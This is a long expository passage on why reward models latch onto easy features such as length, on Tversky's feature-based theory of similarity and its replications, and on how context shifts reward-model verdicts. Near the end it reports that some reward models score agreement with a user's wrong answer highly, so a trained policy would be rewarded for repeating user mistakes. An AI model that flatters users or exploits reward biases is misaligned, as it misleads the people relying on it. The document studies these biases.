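The training loss for reward models suggests why learning an easy feature can interfere with learning a harder one. Each training pair changes the weights less as the model becomes surer of the right answer, so once an easy feature has made the model nearly certain, the pair has almost no further effect on what it learns. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this, where the gradient is the adjustment that an example makes to the weights.

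A preference for one predictive feature over another can arise even in a very small reward model. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of length and accuracy, with both weights starting at zero. In every training pair, the chosen answer is 3 units longer and 1 unit more accurate than the rejected one.

1. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the weight on length grows three times as fast as the weight on accuracy.
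2. The score multiplies each weight by its feature again, so length contributes nine times as much to the gap between the two answers.
3. When the gap reaches 3, length supplies 2.7 of it and accuracy 0.3. The model now gives the chosen answer a probability of 95%, and each pair's influence on the weights has fallen to about a tenth of what it was at the start.
4. Given a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one, the gap is 0.3 − 2.7 = −2.4, so the model gives the accurate answer a probability of only 8%.

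If the training answers had all been equally long, accuracy would have had to supply the whole gap. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines this effect formally: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, again for very wide networks and with only two classes. It also demonstrates the effect in a small ReLU network. After the training points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate the classes, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies against overfitting didn't change that. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability, so the theory can't show which is responsible.

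The small reward model above is linear but still depends heavily on the feature with the larger scale, so Hermann and colleagues' result about linear networks doesn't hold for every dataset. It may not hold for every loss either, since they trained with squared error. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) examines linear models trained with cross-entropy, the family of losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. The data contained a stable feature that was always right and a shortcut that was right for only most examples but varied on a larger scale. The models relied more on the shortcut.

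Long training with cross-entropy approaches the solution that separates all the examples with the smallest possible weights. A feature with values ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to separate examples by the same amount. It can therefore take less weight overall to use the shortcut wherever it works and memorise the remaining examples from incidental details. The trained models did this, and their final training loss was around one billionth, so training hadn't simply stopped too early.

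For reward models, the result implies that a few pairs in which a short answer beats a long one might not be enough to teach the model accuracy. In the four-step example, the model would score such pairs badly, so they would keep a large influence on the weights, and a model with only two weights would have to learn accuracy from them. A network with billions of weights could memorise them instead.

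### More data can reverse the preference

Most of these experiments were small. For example, Hermann and Lampinen trained on 256 examples, which may be too few to learn a difficult feature well. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) varied the amount of data as well as predictivity and availability, in more than 50,000 training runs. Each feature was a parity, meaning whether a hidden half of the digits in a string of length d contains an odd number of ones. A longer string makes the feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive.

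Paren compared a multilayer perceptron, a plain network like those in the earlier studies, with a small transformer, the kind behind today's language models. In the experiment closest to Hermann and Lampinen's, the input contained two features, one with 8 digits and a predictivity of 0.85. The other had 6 to 12 digits and a predictivity of 0.5 to 1.0. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network used the more predictive feature in every combination.

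This qualifies the earlier findings without contradicting them. Availability still mattered with less data, because it affected how many examples a network needed before it used the more predictive feature. The networks could also learn all the features in this experiment, since both kinds of network could learn parities of 16 digits from 8,000 examples when nothing else was predictive.

In a harder test, the networks relied on the shortcut again. Paren combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both the multilayer perceptron and the transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they mostly failed to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more digits. When every example was new, so that memorising was impossible, the multilayer perceptron improved, while the transformer often did worse.

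Across the experiments, the transformers coped better with unreliable features, and the multilayer perceptrons coped better with features that were hard to extract. If that held for reward models, which are transformers, they would be relatively good at learning from inconsistent raters but relatively prone to missing a complicated feature. The difference in architecture may not fully explain these results, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and its learning rate and safeguards against overfitting also differed.

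The transformer struggled partly because it had too little training time. On parities of 18 digits, it scored 75.7% on new examples after training on 8,000 examples, but 50.1% after training on 80,000 for the same number of steps. When Paren lengthened the training in proportion to the data, the transformer trained on the larger dataset scored 100%.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found a related weakness in transformers trained on strings with randomly flipped digits. The transformers could still recover some regular rules, such as parities, but they typically failed on randomly chosen rules, even as their accuracy on the corrupted strings came close to the best possible. The paper measures a rule's complexity by its sensitivity, the average number of input digits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Errors in the input often make a simpler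 rule the best predictor, and the transformers learned the simpler rule.

### Tests on pretrained language models

Reward models start from pretrained language models, whereas nearly all the networks above started from random weights. A feature that is hard to compute from raw input may be easy to read from a pretrained model's activations.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) sets out to explain why the language model BERT relied on word overlap when a better feature was available. After training on pairs of sentences, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of pairs with such an overlap were labeled "entailment". But researchers could recover the better feature, who did what to whom, from BERT's representations with more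 than 90% accuracy.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities decide which feature a model uses. The first is the evidence against the spurious feature, measured as the share of training examples in which it occurs without the target feature, the one that determines the label. The second is extractability, which corresponds to availability. To measure it, they trained a classifier to detect the feature and computed how many bits are needed to transmit the right answers with the classifier's help. If the classifier learns quickly, few bits are needed and the feature is highly extractable.

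The first test used a small network without pretraining, which had to classify sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the data. When the target feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were common.

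Then they trained four pretrained models, BERT, T5, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They built 20 datasets, each with a grammatical rule as the target feature and a correlated spurious feature. In some, the spurious feature was length, with the grammatical sentences tending to be longer. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model became almost perfect. The more extractable the target feature was relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, T5 learned it without any counterexamples.

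GPT-2, which had the weakest correlation, is the closest of the four to the language models that developers now turn into reward models. With 20 datasets, the differences between the correlations could be partly due to chance. Lovering and colleagues also note that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Showing this would require changing how extractable a feature is and measuring whether the model's reliance on it changes.

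More pretraining can change which features are easy. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained RoBERTa models on examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. Only models with abundant pretraining favoured the grammatical rule. Current language models are trained on far more text than any model in that study, so a small 2020 model's preference for surface features doesn't establish that a large current model shares it.

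Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, extended the test to reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. The policy had to write a positive continuation if the prompt had a target feature and a negative one otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. The policy again relied on extractable features. For three target features, ordered from easiest to hardest to extract, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts before the policy earned a high reward on prompts that had only the spurious feature.

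That experiment resembles chatbot training more closely than the others do, but its sentiment classifier was fixed. The results therefore show which features of a prompt the policy learned to use, not how a reward model comes to favour features of a response.

### How available are length and formatting to a reward model?

A reward model should be able to extract length easily. Developers read the score at the last token of a response, and the two responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so the positions of their last tokens differ by exactly their difference in length. A network that represents position at all has that information where it computes the score.

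Formatting is also easy to describe. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several biases by counting line breaks, exclamation marks or the asterisks that mark bold type. These marks often recur throughout an answer, so they are a little like a large object in a picture or an amplified feature in Hermann and colleagues' datasets. Accuracy can depend on a single word, as when "entanglement" replaced "superposition" in the explanation of Schrödinger's cat. In Peters and colleagues' terms, accuracy is a highly sensitive property of a text, unlike length, which hardly changes when one word is replaced.

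But a feature with a short description isn't necessarily easy for a network to learn. A programmer can compute parity in one line, yet Paren's transformers struggled to learn it. Conversely, a pretrained language model may recognise a familiar factual error almost immediately. Researchers therefore have to measure availability on the specific model, for example with Lovering and colleagues' method. None of the studies described here has done this for length and accuracy in a reward model.

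The results on length only partly fit the product rule. Under the rule, a feature that is right half the time has no influence, however available it is. This is consistent with Singhal and colleagues' results on WebGPT and Stack, where balancing the data by length removed the correlation between length and reward. On RLCD the correlation persisted, which doesn't fit the rule unless length was correlated with some other feature that still predicted the label.

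*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in ordinary preference data. Gradient starvation could explain why the large score gaps in Singhal and colleagues' training runs mostly favoured the longer answer. Nobody has tested this by checking whether those easy pairs slowed the learning of other features. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a similar process in language models, where the loss on an example falls as soon as the model learns one easy feature, such as a familiar phrase, even though it has not learned the harder ones.

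Availability doesn't determine whether a feature raises or lowers the score. The older reward model rewarded verbose solutions, while Fein and colleagues found that the four newer ones penalised them. Length may be equally available to all five models, and the data may have changed only the direction of its effect. If so, reversing an imbalance in the data would tend to replace one length bias with its opposite.

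Schwarz's probes for safety classification behaved in a partly similar way. They learned to distinguish attack from defence only when a request's subject no longer separated the training examples. But Schwarz didn't measure how easily each feature could be extracted, so the result doesn't show that availability was the cause.

LLM judges differ because a developer gives them instructions and perhaps a few examples without changing any weights. An easy feature therefore cannot reduce the gradient for another feature while a judge reads its prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), which studied how language models generalise from ambiguous examples in a prompt, notes that extractability is not straightforward to extend to this setting. A judge's preference for long or vague answers must come from its earlier training or from how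 it reads the instructions, and the experiments above provide little evidence about either.

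## How do people decide which features matter in a similarity judgement?

Any two objects share some features and differ in others, so a person who calls them similar gives some features more weight than others. Psychologists call this weight salience. In the most influential account, which is almost fifty years old, the psychologist Amos Tversky divides a feature's salience into a part that stays constant for that feature and a part that depends on the other objects being considered. Tversky studied people, so his work doesn't show whether trained networks behave the same way.

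### From distances to features

Most earlier theories represented objects as points in a space with dimensions such as size and brightness, where closer points stood for more similar objects. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) doubted that human judgements follow the rules of distance. The distance from a point to itself is always zero, but people recognise some pairs of identical stimuli as identical more often than others. Distance is also the same in both directions, but people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

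Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a can't be very far from c. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia had almost nothing in common. Tversky thought this example suggested but didn't prove that similarity breaks the rule, because similarity ratings don't reveal exact distances.

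His alternative, the contrast model, represents each object as a set of features. If A is the set of features of object a, and B the set of features of object b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

- A∩B contains the features that both objects have.
- A−B contains the features that a has and b lacks, and B−A the features that b has and a lacks.
- f gives the salience of a set of features. In the simplest version, it is the sum of the saliences of the individual features.
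- θ, α and β are weights of zero or more, which depend on the task.

Tversky derived this formula from assumptions about how people order pairs by similarity. The main ones are that similarity depends only on the three sets, that adding a common feature or removing a distinctive one increases similarity, and that the combined effect of any two sets does not depend on the third. If these and two more technical conditions hold, some choice of f and the weights will reproduce the order.

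In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati illustrate the model by comparing a toy train with a real one. The saliences in this table are invented.

| Feature | Toy train | Real train | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a train | yes | yes | 4 |
| Runs on rails | yes | yes | 2 |
| Made for play | yes | no | 1 |
| Carries passengers | no | yes | 3 |
| Weighs hundreds of tonnes | no | yes | 2 |

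The common features have a total salience of 6, the toy's own feature has 1, and the real train's own features have 5. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the two similarities are

S(toy, real) = 6 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 4.2

S(real, toy) = 6 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8.

With α and β both at 0.5, the answer would be 3.0 in either direction.

### Why similarity has a direction

In the question "how similar is a to b?", a is the subject and b is the reference point. Tversky assumed that people attend more to the subject, which makes α larger than β. Subtracting one direction from the other gives

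S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)(f(B−A) − f(A−B)).

This is positive when b's own features are more salient than a's, so people should judge a less salient object to be more similar to a more salient one than the other way round. The asymmetry disappears if the objects are equally salient, or if the question has no direction, as in "how similar are a and b to each other?"

Tversky and Itamar Gati tested this on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in one order for the first group and in the reverse order for the second. North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2, and China's to North Korea 13.1. Over all 21 pairs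 the difference averaged only 0.42 points, and for a few, such as West Germany and Austria, it was reversed.

The same asymmetry appeared in an experiment with letters that didn't ask people to judge similarity. People saw two block letters flash one after the other on a noisy screen and reported whether they were the same. They knew one of the letters, called the standard, in advance. They mistakenly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

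The wording of the task also affects how much common features count. Tversky and Gati asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar and another group which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as more similar, and in the second, 70% chose the same pair as more different. These percentages would add up to 100 if difference were the opposite of similarity, but over 20 such comparisons the sum averaged 113.5. The contrast model can account for this if people give common features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference. The students knew far more about the two Germanys, so that pair had more common features and more distinctive ones.

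### Intensity and diagnosticity

The weights θ, α and β depend on the task, while f measures how salient the features are. Tversky proposed that salience has two sources, intensity and diagnosticity. Intensity covers whatever makes a feature stand out by itself, such as the brightness of a light, the loudness of a sound, the size of a letter or the familiarity of an item, and it stays fairly stable across contexts. Diagnosticity is a feature's usefulness for sorting the objects under consideration into groups, so it changes when those objects change. Among actual animals, the feature "real" has no diagnosticity because every animal has it. Adding a mermaid and a centaur to the list makes "real" important because it then separates the animals into two groups.

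It follows that two objects should seem more similar when the context grows to include objects that lack one of their shared features. Tversky called this the extension effect. To test it, he and Gati had students rate the similarity of pairs of neighbouring countries on a 20-point scale. Some students saw eight European pairs, some saw eight American pairs, and others saw four of each. Being European doesn't distinguish any country from the others in an all-European list, but it does in a mixed one, so ratings should be higher in the mixed lists.

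They were higher by an average of 0.57 points, which was just statistically significant. In the published averages, nearly all of the increase came from the American pairs, which gained 1.0 points on average, with seven of the eight rising. The European pairs gained 0.14, with four rising and four falling. The theory predicts a gain for both continents. Each list went to a different group of 30 to 36 students, so some of the difference may reflect differences between the groups.

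Tversky and Gati's design did avoid a problem in earlier work by the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, who found that people rated string instruments as more similar to each other after he added a clarinet to the set. People tend to use the whole rating scale, so they may have given the low ratings to pairs such as violin and clarinet, and higher ratings to the string pairs as a result. Tversky and Gati's lists had no such mismatched pairs, because both countries in every pair came from the same continent.

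### The experiments with faces and countries

The best-known evidence for diagnosticity comes from an experiment with drawings of faces. People saw a neutral face above a row of three others and chose the one most similar to it. One face in the row frowned and one smiled. The third smiled for one group of 50 people and frowned for another group of 50.

Tversky expected the third face to change how people grouped the drawings. In a separate sorting task, people who saw two smiling faces usually paired them, leaving the neutral face with the frowning one. When there were two frowning faces, people usually grouped the neutral face with the smiling one. The similarity choices followed the same pattern, as they should if grouping makes objects seem more similar. The shares for the third face below are 100% minus the other two shares.

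| Third face | Chose the original frowning face | Chose the original smiling face | Chose the third face |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second smiling face | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| A second frowning face | 12% | 80% | 8% |

The frowning face lost 32 percentage points and the smiling face gained 38, even though the neutral face and the two original options had not changed.

Tversky then ran the same kind of test with 20 sets of countries and groups of 35 students. In his published example, students chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland pairs naturally with Hungary, which leaves Sweden to pair with Austria, whereas Norway pairs with Sweden and leaves Hungary to pair with Austria.

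The Austrian example was unusually strong. Its shifts were 35 and 24 points, but the average over all 20 sets was 9. Tversky and Gati report a version in which students ranked the three options. The share of first places shifted by 11 points on average, but in the Austrian set it shifted by only 3 points for Sweden and 15 for Hungary. Tversky and Gati call their context effects "relatively small" and add that a model based on distances may still be a good first approximation.

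### Splitting the vote

In the 1990s, other psychologists pointed out a flaw in these experiments. Suppose half of all people think the neutral face is most like a smile and half think it is most like a frown. When there are two smiling faces to choose from, the people who favour a smile split between them, so the original smiling face gets 25% and the frowning face gets 50%. With two frowning faces, the shares are reversed. This substitution effect shifts each original face's share by 25 points, even though nobody's view of the similarities has changed.

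Tversky's percentages allow a rough check. If every vote for the third face goes back to the original face with the same expression, the frowning side gets 44% in one group and 20% in the other. That 24-point difference remains even though the correction is strict, since some people may have chosen the third face for reasons other than its expression. For Austria, the same calculation gives Sweden's side 49% when Poland is an option and 40% when Norway is. That 9-point difference is about three students in a group of 35.

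Asking people to rank all three options is a better solution. If someone ranks the frowning face above the original smiling face, adding a second smiling face shouldn't change that order just by splitting the vote, but a real change in similarity should. Tversky also used rankings, but he analysed only which option came first, so vote splitting could still affect the result.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated both experiments with larger samples and a preregistered plan. Their participants first chose the most similar option, as in the original, and then ranked all three. The table shows shifts in percentage points, and a positive number is a shift in the direction Tversky predicted.

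| Material | Participants | Average shift in choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 254 Dutch students | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces | 202 online workers | +18.3 | +17.5 |
| Countries | 198 Dutch students | +7.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries | 201 online workers | +4.4 | +1.2 |

Evers and Lakens report an average effect on choices of 4.75 points, although the plain mean of the four studies is 6.9. Either way, they reproduced Tversky's pattern at a smaller size. The pattern largely disappeared in the rankings, where the average shift across all 40 comparisons, 38 of them about countries, was about 0.4 points. In their meta-analysis of the four studies, the ranking effect was 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.25), not significantly different from zero.

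About 80% of the Dutch students in the sorting task paired the faces as Tversky predicted, but the similarity judgements of other Dutch students didn't follow those pairings. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that grouping reliably changes similarity. However, the confidence interval doesn't rule out a small effect, and the online workers' rankings of faces did shift significantly. Evers and Lakens suggest that the online result may be a fluke, or that diagnosticity works only for features that people can see, such as the shape of a mouth. The second explanation would also have to account for why the Dutch students, who saw the same faces, showed no effect.

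### Other ways in which context matters

Similarity judgements do depend on context, but grouping may be the wrong explanation. In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) tested grouping against an alternative explanation, that people give more weight to whichever dimension varies most among the options.

Suppose people choose which of three faces is most similar to a target face. The first has the target's eyes but a different mouth, and the second has the target's mouth but different eyes. The third has the same mouth as the first, and eyes unlike any of the others. People asked to sort these four faces group them by mouth, putting the first with the third and the second with the target, so Tversky's theory predicts that adding the third face will make people choose the second more often. But the three options have three kinds of eyes and only two kinds of mouth.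 If people give more weight to the eyes because they vary more, adding the third face should make them choose the first more often.

The first option did slightly better, with 50.2% of choices against 49.0%. When the third face instead had a feature that matched the target, the option that shared that feature did slightly worse, with 48.5% against 50.8%. Both differences fit the theory based on variation and go against the one based on grouping. Vote-splitting can't explain them, because fewer than 1% of choices went to the third face. But shifts of one or two points are very small compared with Tversky's.

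Goldstone and colleagues found a larger effect with coloured wedges. They compared three options with a standard, two at a time. Each number is an option's distance from the standard, in steps.

| Option | Size | Colour | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B is one step further from the standard than A in size and in colour, but two steps closer in angle. Someone who concentrates on the biggest difference will therefore choose B over A. By the same rule, they will choose C over B because of colour, and A over C because of size. If each option had a fixed similarity to the standard, nobody could consistently prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Yet 25 of the 58 participants showed this cycle, compared with about 7 expected from random choices. The researchers had adjusted the stimuli for each person so that the three dimensions were equally salient,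 and pilot tests without the adjustment found no cycles. So the experiment shows that context can alter similarity, but not how often that happens with ordinary objects.

Context can also have the opposite effect to diagnosticity. In consumer research, adding a slightly worse version of a product makes the better version more popular, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues propose that diagnosticity has been hard to replicate because the two effects compete (*Context effects in similarity judgments*).

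They recruited 210 people to choose which of three spirals was most similar to a target spiral. Two of the options differed from the target by the same number of steps, one being larger and the other smaller. The third varied in size. Take the case where it was larger than the target:

1. When the third spiral was much closer to the target than the other two, most people chose it.
2. When it was about the same size as the larger option, that option lost choices and the smaller one gained, as in Tversky's experiments.
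3. When it was clearly larger than the larger option, and so a worse match for the target, the larger option gained.

A second experiment with vertical lines gave the same sequence when the third line was longer than the target but not when it was shorter, probably because people generally preferred shorter lines.

Tversky's theory can't predict both effects, because the third spiral belongs with the larger option in both steps 2 and 3. Vote-splitting can't produce attraction, since it can only take choices away from a similar option. But Yearsley and colleagues asked for choices rather than rankings, so vote-splitting could still explain step 2. Their evidence for attraction is therefore stronger than their evidence for diagnosticity.

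Their own model adds a bonus and a penalty for context. Write Sim for the similarity of two objects considered alone, T for the target, A for an option and C for another option. With one contextual object, the model reduces to

Sim(A,T; C) = Sim(A,T) + Sim(A,C) × [g·Sim(A,T) − h·Sim(C,T)],

where g and h are positive constants. The first factor means that only a contextual object similar to A has much influence. The bracket decides the direction. Suppose that g and h are both 1, A's similarity to the target is 0.5 and its similarity to C is 0.8. If C is a better match for the target, at 0.6, A loses 0.08. If C is a worse match, at 0.4, A gains 0.08. The model fitted the data well, but the formal comparison was only with a version that had no context effects at all, which is not a demanding rival.

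### Is similarity an empty idea?

If similarity changes with the question, the other options and the order of comparison, it may explain very little. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had argued this in 1972, calling similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". Saying that John is like Bill tells a listener almost nothing until the speaker adds that both are keen chess players, and then the word "like" is no longer needed. Goodman also argued that which bags at an airport are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A spectator compares them by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination.

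Counting shared properties isn't enough to judge similarity. Suppose that belonging to any given set of objects counts as a property. Two objects then share one property for each set that contains them both. In a world of n objects, each of the other n − 2 can be in or out of such a set, so the two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. With ten objects, every pair shares 256 properties, so by this count a swan is as similar to a teapot as to another swan. The count can distinguish between pairs only if it is restricted to properties that matter, and which properties matter varies with the occasion.

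Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that a claim of similarity must specify respects, the ways in which two things are alike. They argue that people don't have to settle these beforehand, because the act of comparing settles them in a systematic way. In one of their experiments, when each person saw only one pair, sunrise and sunset were rated less similar than sunrise and sunbeam. When people saw both pairs together, the order reversed. Sunrise and sunset by themselves draw attention to the opposite times of day at which they happen, but comparison with sunbeam makes it obvious how much else they have in common.

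In *Splitting the Differences*, Markman and Gentner (1993) propose that people first line up the two objects' structures, and that this determines which commonalities and differences they notice. This may partly explain how people decide which features matter. A car and a motorcycle both have wheels, so the number of wheels is a difference within something they share, which Markman and Gentner call an alignable difference. The car's roof is a nonalignable difference because it has no counterpart on the motorcycle. The contrast model would simply count both as distinctive features.

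The respects in which people compare things also change in regular ways with age and knowledge. Medin and colleagues cite research in which physics beginners sorted problems by surface features and experts sorted them by underlying principles. A typical five-year-old who is asked why a cloud is like a sponge answers that both are round and fluffy, while an adult answers that both hold water and give it back later.

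This is a fair reply to the charge that similarity is arbitrary, since a judgement can depend on context and still be predictable. But much of Goodman's criticism still holds. If the process of comparison determines the respects in which two things are compared, then most of the explanation comes from a theory of that process, and "similarity" is a name for the result.

### Who chooses the features?

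The contrast model starts from sets of features and doesn't explain where they come from. Tversky acknowledged this, describing the features as the product of an earlier process in which a person extracts a short list from everything they know about an object. He warned that any test of the model also tests the researcher's choice of features. If a prediction fails, the researcher can keep the model and revise the list.

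*On the Similarity of Features* (1988) argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so features can't be defined in advance or independently of context. For example, the two smiling mouths in Tversky's drawings of faces were slightly different, so anyone who counted them as one feature, "smiling", must already have judged them to be alike. Medin and colleagues describe a more practical worry that critics might raise, a "hidden contract" in which researchers and participants find the same features natural. Results would then look stable because nobody had tried the features that would change them.

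It is best to collect the features before looking at the similarity judgements. Tversky did this with 12 vehicles. He had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair and another 40 list each vehicle's features, which produced 324 features in all. The numbers of common and distinctive features together correlated 0.72 with the ratings. Giving more weight to features that more people had mentioned raised the correlation to 0.87. Deriving the weights from the ratings themselves instead gave a correlation of 0.94.

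The figure of 0.87 is good evidence that the model does more than redescribe the data, because the people who supplied the features never saw the ratings. The improvement to 0.94 is weaker evidence, since fitting the weights to the ratings was bound to help. The diagnosticity experiments had a similar safeguard, because separate groups sorted the countries, which fixed the direction of each prediction independently of the similarity judgements. Neither safeguard fully answers the circularity objection, because people who list "has wheels" for both a bus and a cart have already decided that the wheels are the same kind of thing.

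### Similarity as an inference

Extension and variation both suggest that context matters because a shared feature is a reason to group two objects when it is rare among the objects under consideration, but not when all of them have it. Goldstone and colleagues give the example of zebras and tigers, which seem more alike because both have stripes and few other animals do. On this view, a similarity judgement is an inference about whether two objects belong together, and how much evidence each common feature provides depends on a contrast class, the set of alternatives the person has in mind.

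One standard measure of that evidence is −log₂ p bits, where p is the share of the contrast class that has the feature. "European" is worth 0 bits in an all-European list, where p is 1, and 1 bit in a list that is half European. If one animal in 16 had stripes, stripes would be worth 4 bits among animals in general and 0 bits among striped animals. The extension effect then follows from the rules of evidence, without a separate principle about grouping.

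In 2001, the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths developed a general theory of this kind, in which the similarity of two objects reflects how likely one is to have some unknown property, given that the other has it. People find Nepal more similar to China than China to Nepal, but Gentner argues that Tenenbaum and Griffiths's formula predicts the opposite. The contrast model accounts for this asymmetry by giving less weight to the distinctive features of the reference point, which is China in the more natural phrasing, "Nepal is similar to China."

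An inference also needs a contrast class, and Goodman's question about respects applies to that class too. Goldstone and colleagues found that the objects people see help to set it. They drew shapes A and B in different orientations, with lines of the same thickness. Shape C was B with thicker lines, so it differed from A in one more way and should have seemed less similar to A than B did. People who saw both pairs together rated the similarity of A and B at 274 and of A and C at 224, on a scale up to 550. People who saw only one of the pairs gave average ratings of 265 for A and B and 259 for A and C, which were not significantly different.

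The likely reason is that people don't think of line thickness as something two shapes share until they see a thicker line. On control drawings, where the differences were obvious from the start, the gap between the two pairs was about the same in both conditions, so people who saw single pairs were not just less attentive. Goldstone and colleagues had hoped the extra difference would make A and C seem more similar than A and B, but in this experiment it only stopped them from seeming less similar.

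## How does context change which feature decides?

The prompt can change which feature decides a verdict. Lists raised one reward model's scores on requests for how-to guides but made almost no difference over a broad mix of prompts. The deciding feature can also depend on the other answers available and on whether a developer asks the evaluator to score one answer or choose between two.

An ordinary reward model reads one prompt and one response at a time, so the other candidates can't affect a response's score. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.5, adding a third answer changes neither number, and the Bradley–Terry odds of A over B stay at about 1.65 to 1. The scores also can't produce cycles like the ones Goldstone and colleagues found with coloured wedges, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, C can't score higher than A. The set of candidates matters only because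 it determines which features differ between the answers and can therefore decide the winner.

When an LLM judge reads several responses together, each response can change how it judges the others. Scoring each response in a separate call prevents this, because the judge, like a reward model, then has no other responses in its input.

### When the user suggests an answer

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour an answer because the user has already suggested it. They added a suggested answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to the user's message and scored the possible replies. For each reward model, they kept only questions on which it had scored the right answer highest without a suggestion. A model unaffected by the suggestion would therefore still score the right answer highest every time.

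| Reward model | Favours the user's answer when it is wrong | Favours the user's answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B is the clearest case of a reward model favoring agreement with the user. It kept almost all of its correct verdicts when the user was right but changed more than half of them when the user was wrong. A policy trained on its scores would often get a higher reward for repeating a user's mistake than for correcting it.

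The other rows are harder to interpret. DeBERTa favoured the right answer on all of its questions before the suggestion, but on only 60.2% after the user suggested that same answer. A preference for agreeing with the user can't explain that drop. DeBERTa was close to chance on several of these tasks, so many of its original correct verdicts were probably lucky, and any change to the prompt might have changed them. Skywork-Llama-8B also lost about 11% of its correct verdicts when the user was right, so some of its 30.8% may be instability. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt would have been a way to measure this.

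Agreement is a feature of the prompt and response together. The reply "The answer is 42" agrees with the user only if the user has suggested 42, so examining responses without their prompts can't reveal agreement.

### Does the right length depend on the prompt?

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that context changes which feature decides. They suggest that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a short one. Their best-known figures don't test this, because they sorted pairs of answers by whether people chose the shorter one, not by the kind of question. A reward model they trained on WebGPT misranked 64% of the pairs in which people had chosen the shorter answer, which they called "length-neutral", but only 19% of the others, which they called "length-sensitive".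 *Reward Bias Substitution* repeats this as a result about "length-sensitive prompts", which the sorting doesn't support. The figures do show that the reward model strongly favoured long answers.

A second experiment, by Bu and colleagues, is more directly relevant to the claim. They took questions from online forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and found that the correlation between people's ratings and answer length differed from forum to forum. To measure how much a reward model relied on length, they lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and compared the model's accuracy in the two cases. The ordinary reward model relied on length more than a debiased one did in every forum. However, the experiment covered only four forums, and the lengthened answers may also have contained more information.

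Bu and colleagues also built a reward model whose preference for length could vary:

reward = q(x, y) + w(x) · ℓ(x, y),

where q is a quality score, ℓ is a score for length, and w is a weight that the network predicts from the prompt x. With a weight of 0.8 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the same extra length counts eight times as much on the first.

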